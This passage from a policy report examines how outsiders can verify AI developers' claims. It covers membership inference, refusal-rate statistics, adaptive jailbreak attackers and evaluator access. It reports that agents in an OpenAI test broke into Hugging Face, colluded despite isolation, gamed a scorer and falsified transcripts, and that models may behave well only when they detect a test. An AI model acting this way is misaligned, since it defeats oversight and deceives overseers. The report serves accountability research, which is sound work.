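| Lark could not help build a weapon even if its filter failed | Ask the same questions without the filter or refusal training | Safeguards off | Abilities that better prompting would bring out |
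| Lark has no hidden behaviour | Retrain it slightly, or examine its internal workings | Model internals | Behaviour that nobody knows how to look for |
| We did not train on this publisher's archive | Compare Lark's word probabilities for published and unpublished articles | Model internals | Use of a few single articles |
| We do not train on users' chats | Search the datasets and trace where each came from | Training records | Data missing from the records |
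| Our published test results are complete | Rerun a sample of the tests and read the original logs | Internal logs and staff | Tests that nobody recorded |
| We would notice if Heron left its authorised scope | Stage violations and see whether the monitors flag them | Internal logs and staff | Violations unlike the staged ones |
| The Lark on sale is the Lark we tested | Compare the two models' answers statistically | Public use, plus answers from the tested version | Later changes |

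Access to the material in one row does not give a tester access to the material in the others. For example, a tester with all of Lark's parameters still could not find out whether a manager had overruled the safety team.

Limited time also restricts what evaluators can check. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators had about a week or less for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

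*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance by the auditors' access, time and methods. At the first, auditors spend weeks or a few months on one system and trust most of what the company tells them, at a cost of perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. They would catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not deliberate concealment. At the second, the audit takes months and costs $1 million or more, and auditors see samples of the logs and repeat some of the company's own tests. That should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, though they could still miss an undisclosed training run. The two highest levels, which aim to detect deception, were not yet feasible in January 2026.

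The cost estimates are very rough, but even $1 million is hardly an obstacle for the largest developers. That sum is more than a day's revenue for Tarnfield.

### Looking for a text in the training data

Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method uses the probability the model gives each successive word. Training on a text makes its words more probable, so unusually high probabilities suggest that the text was in the data. But a standard legal notice is easy to predict even for a model that was never trained on it. Better methods therefore compare the model's probabilities with those of a reference model trained without the text.

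Researchers usually score a method for detecting training data by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and nearly all the scores were below 0.6. They gave two main explanations. First, developers train large models on enormous collections, usually using each text about once, so one document leaves little trace. Second, texts outside the collection overlap heavily with those inside it. About a third of the seven-word sequences in the held-back Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data.

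Some earlier studies reported much better results, but they compared old texts from the training data with newer texts from outside it. A method could do well on that test by detecting differences in date or topic.

The methods might have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to make one of the strongest known methods as effective as possible. It did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74, which supports the explanation that a single pass leaves little trace.

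Two studies from October 2026 used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, so the researchers knew which texts it contained. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched texts from inside and outside the data by wording and, where they could, by date and quality. The best of 18 methods for telling them apart scored 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the texts shifted scores by as much as 0.42, so a careless comparison can be very misleading.

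In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one from each pair, and inserted the chosen documents while repeating a late stage of a one-billion-parameter model's training. For reference, they used the developer's original model, which had seen the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. This was as close a match as an outside tester could hope for. With the threshold set so that their detection method wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once. A refined score with separate thresholds for each type of text raised that to 31.4%.

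The lower figure would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. Suppose 10,000 authors each test one work, and the developer trained on 1,000 of the works. The method would correctly flag 38 and wrongly flag 90, so most positive results would be wrong. It would probably not flag the diabetes nurse's handbook, even though the handbook ended up in Lark's training data, and if it did, she could not rely on the result.

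Collections are far easier to detect than single documents because many faint traces add up, as *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) had argued. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A publisher could pair its published articles with similar ones it had never released. Repetition also helps, and the method detected most papers individually once they had appeared between four and eight times.

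However, 13 pairs were enough only with the ideal reference model. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs when they used an earlier public version of the same model as the reference. Frontier developers generally publish neither early versions of their models nor the details needed to train one, and many do not give customers full word probabilities. A publisher testing a closed model would therefore need help from the developer or a court. The experiment also used a model far smaller than commercial ones.

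The coin-toss design could also test a promise not to train on chats. Investigators could write several hundred pairs of distinctive texts, paste one of each pair into ordinary Lark accounts, and check whether Tarnfield's next model responds differently to the pasted texts than to the others. A clear difference would be strong evidence that the promise was false. Finding no difference would be much weaker evidence that the promise was kept, because Tarnfield might have trained on other chats and filtered these out.

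### Proof from the records

A developer could instead create evidence while it trains. In a proof-of-training-data scheme, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The developer computes a hash of each batch of data (a short code that changes if anything in the batch changes) and lodges the hashes with an auditor.
2. It saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the order of the batches and the training settings.
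3. The auditor picks some intervals at random, checks their data against the hashes, and repeats the training from one saved copy to the next.
4. If the result differs from the saved copy by more than the small variations between computers can explain, the records are false.

If training is divided into 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified the data for ten, an auditor who repeats 100 intervals chosen at random has about a 65% chance of catching at least one falsified interval. If the developer has hidden an embarrassing dataset in a single interval, the chance is 10%. Repeating a tenth of the training would cost about $700,000 for Lark and $56 million for Heron, on the earlier assumptions about retraining costs.

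Even a perfect proof shows only that certain data produced a certain model, not that the developer had the right to use the data. A developer could train one model on pirated books, use it to generate synthetic text, and truthfully prove that the next model was trained only on that text.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they still need to become more efficient for the large computations involved. Brundage and colleagues reserve them for their third level, which they thought might be ready by early 2027 with heavy investment.

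Lawsuits are a cruder way to check a developer's claims, but they already work. A copyright plaintiff can use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, to see what a developer collected. In the case that Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, the judge drew on such evidence in a June 2025 ruling to describe how the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. The training-data summaries discussed earlier would not have revealed those downloads.

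Inspection is slow, and the developer usually controls the conditions under which it takes place. In the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched training data on machines that OpenAI provided. The newspaper's lawyers told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI engineers had erased some of the search results, apparently by accident. OpenAI disputed this account. Court orders also commonly forbid experts to publish what they see, so the public may learn little unless a judge includes it in a ruling.

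### How many clean tests a refusal rate needs

Claims about guardrails are easier to test because a tester can ask the model questions and count the failures, but it is hard to know how many questions to ask.

If each question has the same chance *p* of getting past a filter, independently of the others, the chance that *n* questions are all blocked is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still plausible after such a run is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 tests in which nothing gets through, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the filter fails at most 1% of the time.

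A single failure raises the number of tests required:

| Claimed refusal rate | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| 99% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

In the earlier example, Lark's filter stopped 970 of 1,000 questions. By this standard, Tarnfield could claim a rate of at least about 96%, slightly less than the 97% it measured.

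Requiring a filter to pass every test would be a mistake. A filter that actually stops 99.5% of questions exceeds the 99% standard, but it has only about a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests. Regulators should allow some failures and require a larger sample.

Testers need raised limits because Tarnfield suspends accounts that repeatedly seek help with crime. If it suspended a tester after 20 questions with no failures, the tester could conclude only that the failure rate was probably below 14%. To check a claimed refusal rate of 99.9%, the tester would need about 150 such accounts.

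The questions must also differ from one another. A tester could reword each of 100 questions 30 times, but if all versions of a question get the same result, those 3,000 tests are no more informative than 100 and support only a 97% refusal rate. Grading errors also weaken the evidence. If an automated grader misses a third of the harmful answers, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers after a run with no detected failures rises from 3/*n* to 4.5/*n*.

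### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the calculation

The calculation covers only questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. It does not cover an attacker, who learns from each refusal until a question works and then uses that question repeatedly.

If one in every 100,000 phrasings defeats Lark's filter, a tester who tries 3,000 at random has a 97% chance of finding none of them, and can then honestly report a refusal rate of at least 99.9%. An attacker who uses a program to try 100,000 phrasings has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. That attacker, and anyone who reads about the phrasing online, can then defeat the filter every time.

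A refusal rate shows how a model responds to ordinary users and unskilled criminals. To measure resistance to determined attackers, it is better to record how many hours skilled testers spent before they first got through, what access they had, and whether the same method worked on other subjects. The test is harder to pass when testers have deeper access. Charnock and colleagues report that attacks using a model's internals can find weaknesses that questioning the model misses. If testers with that advantage fail for weeks, outsiders with less access will probably struggle too, though nobody can put a precise figure, such as 99.9%, on that likelihood.

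### When a model can tell that it is under test

Tests of uncontrolled behaviour can also mislead because a model may notice signs that it is being tested. For example, the invented company may have no history, the incriminating email may sit at the top of the inbox, or the scenario may resemble published evaluations. If training has rewarded good behaviour mainly in scenes like these, the model may behave well there and differently elsewhere. Passing even ten thousand such tests would then show only how the model behaves when a situation looks like a test.

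Models can often distinguish evaluations from real use. In a 2025 study, Needham and colleagues had models classify transcripts as one or the other. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for the human comparison group. Anthropic reported the same year that about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included remarks by the model that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, warned that the model's low rates of deception might partly reflect this awareness. Newer models have since replaced both, and these figures probably understate what current models can detect.

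Remarks in a transcript about being tested give only a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, since a model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them. Testers with access to a model's internals can run experiments that are impossible with questions and answers alone. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour rose somewhat in some of their tests.

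Reading a model's reasoning can also help check a claim. When the non-profit METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review also found many cases of cheating. METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", so some of its confidence depended on statements from the company whose model it was testing.

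The most direct way to check a disclosed claim is to examine what models do in real work, which requires access to internal logs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a first attempt in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

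### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal research prototype not intended for release, so testing OpenAI's products would not have covered it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what outsiders could check. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed.

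OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They established from this material that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had recognised that the attack was outside their task.

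The investigators also checked whether the evidence was complete. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample could not show how many agents had communicated without attacking anyone. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This comparison of two separate records is worth copying because it tests the developer's selection without relying on the developer's assurances.

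There was a good deal that they could not do or see:

- They could not put questions to the main model. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly and had to request each dataset.
- They did not examine earlier incidents in training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.
- They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.
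- They did not study how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small and obvious cases. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents. The main one, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident on a smaller scale. It made mistakes and tended to describe the other agents' conduct too kindly, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

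OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond the removals noted in the report. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. It also admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some drafting choices, though it stood by its findings.

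On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called its scope far too narrow, and one argued that it should not be called independent because OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite METR again. The objection to its independence goes too far for the seven questions, on which METR published embarrassing findings and explained how it had reached them. The complaint about scope is stronger, because a disclosure law would most need to check what a company claims about its monitoring, and METR's terms excluded that question. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

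According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI did its own investigation of the cause in training and found that it may have inadvertently rewarded some of the behaviour. Axios also reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena that week. With a subpoena, the attorney general can demand records that METR could only request.

### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

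Even a perfect test is useless to customers if the model they receive differs from the one tested. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during a 20-day evaluation before release. After release, the developer may alter the model's hidden instructions, loosen a filter, or switch to a compressed version that is cheaper to run, without changing the model's name.

A tester can look for such changes with a statistical signature. While examining Lark, the tester would ask it a few hundred fixed questions, many times each, and record how often each answer appeared. Later the tester would ask the public version the same questions. If the proportions differed by more than chance would explain, something has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this approach in 2024 to test 31 services that rented out Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers that did not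 match the original model's.

A mismatch is a reason for the auditor to test again, but it does not mean that the product has become less safe, since a harmless new instruction could also cause one. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of comparison in their second level, and propose that audit findings lapse when the facts behind them change.

A developer that wanted to cheat could send a known tester's questions to a more cautious version of its model. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. Their software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Raised limits make this easier because the developer knows which accounts belong to testers. The signature check should therefore use ordinary accounts that the developer cannot recognise.

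The check is much simpler for a downloadable model. Tarnfield could publish the hash of Lark's weights in its system card, and anyone could compare it with the hash of the file they downloaded. This check would not cover the messaging app, where Tarnfield can run a different version on its own servers.

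## Who gets access: researchers, auditors and government testers

Anyone can check the hash of a downloaded model, but most other checks on a developer's claims require the developer's permission. A researcher who proceeds without it may lose her account or face a lawsuit. Developers give some outsiders access, mostly ones they choose, and several laws and bills would give others a right to it.

### What stops an unpaid researcher

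Suppose a university researcher suspects that Lark, a messaging assistant made by the invented developer Tarnfield, answers weapons questions in Swahili that it would refuse in English. She can download Lark's weights and test its refusal training on her own computer without risking a ban. But Lark's filter runs on Tarnfield's servers, so to test the filter she has to send several hundred forbidden questions through the app.

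Tarnfield's terms of service would probably not allow it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that the terms for popular systems prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The terms let developers close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether it copied existing images.

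A ban also cuts a researcher off from the model for all her other work, so some researchers choose safer subjects. Longpre and colleagues based this on informal talks with peers who do such research. They did not hear from people who had given up before starting, so the real effect may be larger.

A lawsuit is less likely than a ban but more frightening. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond what it authorised. The Supreme Court read that law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so using a valid account to ask a question the company forbids probably does not violate it. The researcher's legal position would be weaker if Tarnfield banned her and she opened a second account to finish the test.

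Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and a developer might argue that its filter is such a lock. Researchers asked for an exemption to study generative AI, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024, largely because the researchers' difficulties came from terms of service and account bans rather than Section 1201.

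Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that it does not necessarily apply to all AI research. A study of whether Lark gives bad advice to depressed teenagers, for instance, is not obviously about security. The policy also does not stop companies from suing. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that OpenAI has already accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright case.

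### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. One was a legal safe harbour, under which a developer would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. The researcher would have to report a flaw promptly, respect other people's data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer could not be the sole judge of good faith, a role Meta and Anthropic then held under their own policies.

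Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would also try not to suspend such researchers, and would reinstate anyone it had suspended by mistake.

Criminals could claim to be researchers. This is easy to handle in lawsuits, because a court can look at what the person did and deny protection to someone who sold a working attack. Account bans are harder, because an automated system has to decide within minutes whether a user asking forty questions about nerve agents is a chemist or someone planning to kill. The 2024 proposal suggests that universities and other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and give them access under the institution's key, with the institution responsible for any misuse.

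A 2025 follow-up proposal, also led by Longpre, covers what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It recommends a standard reporting form, company programmes that accept reports of safety flaws as well as security ones, and a shared channel for passing reports between developers. The channel matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

Developers have adopted parts of this. The table draws on the 2025 review by Klyman and colleagues, CyberScoop's description of Anthropic's disclosure terms, and the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March.

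| Developer | What it offers | What it leaves out or restricts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal protection for research on "model issues" and some academic safety research; rewards for hijacked agents and similar flaws | Jailbreaks, except in private campaigns |
| Anthropic | Rewards for new jailbreaks that work across the most dangerous subjects | Publishing a flaw without first notifying the company |
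| Cohere | Permission to stress-test and attack its API | An explicit legal promise |
| Google and Meta | Rewards and legal protection for security research | Wider safety research |

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour that any company can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support the researcher if someone else does.

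Most of these schemes would not help the researcher with the Swahili questions. A bounty pays for one reproducible flaw that the company can fix. She wants to measure how often a filter fails, and most of her questions may reveal no flaw. OpenAI's public programme would consider rewarding a way to evade an account ban, but it excludes the jailbreaks she would be counting. Its separate bounty for biological risks accepts jailbreaks, but OpenAI selects the participants and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. She could help improve the model through that bounty, but she could not tell the public whether a published refusal rate was true.

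### Researchers vetted by a regulator

Klyman and colleagues think lawmakers should mandate safe harbours if companies don't adopt them, and cite European rules for social media as a precedent. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed her funding and can keep the data secure. If she passes, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data she needs to study a systemic risk, such as harm to minors. She brings her own funding and must publish her results free of charge.

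A platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it does not have the data, or if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness. The main difference from a company's own access programme is that the regulator decides.

The record is short because researchers could apply for non-public data only from 29 October 2025, more than a year and a half after the Act took full effect. Enforcement has centred on an easier duty in the same article, to give researchers access to data that is already public on the platform. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too difficult. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers and partly for misleading verification badges and a poor advertising archive. If platforms resist sharing public posts, AI developers are likely to resist sharing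 their training logs much more strongly.

Senator Chris Coons, a sponsor of the AI Systems Transparency Act (ASTA), has already written an American version. His Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which he proposed in 2021 and reintroduced in 2023, would have the National Science Foundation review research proposals. Social media companies would have to supply the data for approved projects under privacy and security safeguards, and the FTC would enforce the law. Congress has not passed it.

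It would adapt fairly easily to AI. The researcher would send her plan for the Swahili test to the Foundation. If the Foundation approved it, Tarnfield would have to raise her limits and leave her account alone, and the FTC would set rules for storing any dangerous answers she obtained. If Tarnfield refused, it would be committing a violation that the FTC could punish. The law would also have to specify who pays for the computing, because an AI researcher needs to run the model, whereas a social media researcher mainly needs a copy of existing records. The cost would be small for a few thousand questions.

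Neither FTC bill is known to give outsiders a right of access. FedScoop reports that outsiders could advise the FTC on its rules under H.R. 8094. But someone who doubted a published figure could do little more than complain to the agency. WGMD's summary of ASTA doesn't mention outside access either.

### Auditors

A vetted researcher chooses what to study, while an auditor checks whether a company has followed a standard, such as a law or the company's own safety framework. The audit normally covers the whole standard.

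Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. Two California proposals from 2025 took different approaches. As first written, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. That could encourage developers to look for the most lenient certifier, since its certificate would give them the same protection. AB 1405 would regulate auditors by requiring them to enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and it would let the public report misconduct.

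California may go further. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a state report of 16 November that recommends changes to California's AI safety laws. It also cites a press release on mandatory standards and oversight that the governor issued two days later.

In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would have the Commerce Department's CAISI license private auditors to check whether large developers complied with the Act and to assess the risk measures in their safety frameworks, according to Mondaq. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. They would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts. That legal duty would prevent a developer from using a confidentiality clause to stop its evaluator from reporting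 those risks.

Developers would presumably pay for these audits, as companies do for financial ones. The regulator would be the main reader. How much the public saw would depend on how well the law limited redactions.

Audits can also discourage a company from looking for its own failures, since anything it writes down may become evidence against it. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour. A developer that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it could receive a lower penalty or none, except in serious or bad-faith cases.

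### Government testers

In the United States and Britain, governments test frontier models mostly by invitation. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. Taxpayers, not developers, fund both institutes, but the institutes rely on developers for access because neither has the legal power to demand a model. The developer learns most of what the institutes find, and the public usually gets a summary.

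Invited testing can still find important flaws. In 2025 CAISI combined two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent into an attack that could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 keeps access voluntary, directing officials to create a process through which developers may give the government early access to models, according to Mondaq. Senator Cantwell's framework would instead require continuous testing by government and independent experts, as well as audits before a covered model is released, MeriTalk reports.

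Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model without the developer's consent, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can do so when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The requests for information it sent in August are therefore a natural step before an evaluation.

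American prosecutors can also force a developer to open its records, though usually only after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed six incidents in September. The two figures may use different definitions, and Bonta's is an allegation, but the state can ask for the logs behind both in the lawsuit.

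### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the full pledge. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step.

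On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). AP reported that the accord also covers companies' internal controls. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties of its own, but the FTC might be able to treat a broken promise as deception.

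Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. It is also setting up three tiers of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report on those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and much wider access.

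On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is looking for attempts by models to undermine the measures that keep them under control. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR is to look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed and, in a separate assessment, check whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it. Transluce is examining whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are adequate, and plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results to decide whether to release a model.

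The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI. METR's terms come from CNA, and Apollo's come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Code, training data, training logs and intermediate models, for agreed models, periods and questions |
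| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI holds back for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly | Apollo's own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

Apollo may interview only staff whom OpenAI has authorised and selected. But OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable, and Apollo may publicly describe the limits of its work.

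Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He is right about Apollo, at least, because its four-month project on agreed questions is neither ongoing nor equivalent to an employee's access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers worry the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

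### What METR could tell the public

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. They came from a project that began before Amodei's pledge and was separate from the embedded team, but they are the best indication so far of what such access can achieve.

METR spent eleven weeks estimating how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate.

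In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators state that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions. The evaluators had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

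METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

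In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. No outsider could have learned from the public report how close the estimate was to that threshold. This omission is a stronger argument for access than the acceleration figure itself, because a disclosure law would have to cover statements like this one, which are defensible but leave out a doubt the company has recorded elsewhere.

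### Leaks

Developers object to outside access mainly because evaluators could leak trade secrets or give attackers useful information. Evaluators often need the same evidence that competitors would most like to have. For example, a training method may explain both why a model is dangerous and why it performs well. CNA reports that, before the October announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish.

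Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the November redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

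Trade secrets, like details of safeguards, are a reason to keep evidence from the public but not from a regulator. Under the voluntary arrangements, the developer decides what to redact, and the evaluator can only object. A law could let an official settle the dispute, as a European regulator does when a platform cites trade secrets. Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises and equipment and observe a waiting period before joining a competitor. OpenAI's protocols include both a secure on-site environment and waiting periods. Developers already trust hundreds of their own employees with these secrets, many of whom later move to rival companies.

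### Auditors who depend on their clients

Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but evaluators can have other conflicts of interest. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant in that position might have to withdraw. He adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

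METR has still published unwelcome findings about both OpenAI and Anthropic. But when ARI and its allies called for mandatory audits in their September letter, they pointed out that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow.

Mandatory audits would not be enough if developers still chose their auditors. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors hired by the factories. The factories also polluted less. A federal agency could do the same for AI by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder with so few frontier developers and qualified auditors, but the agency could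 still choose the auditors and rotate them every few years.

### Too few qualified people

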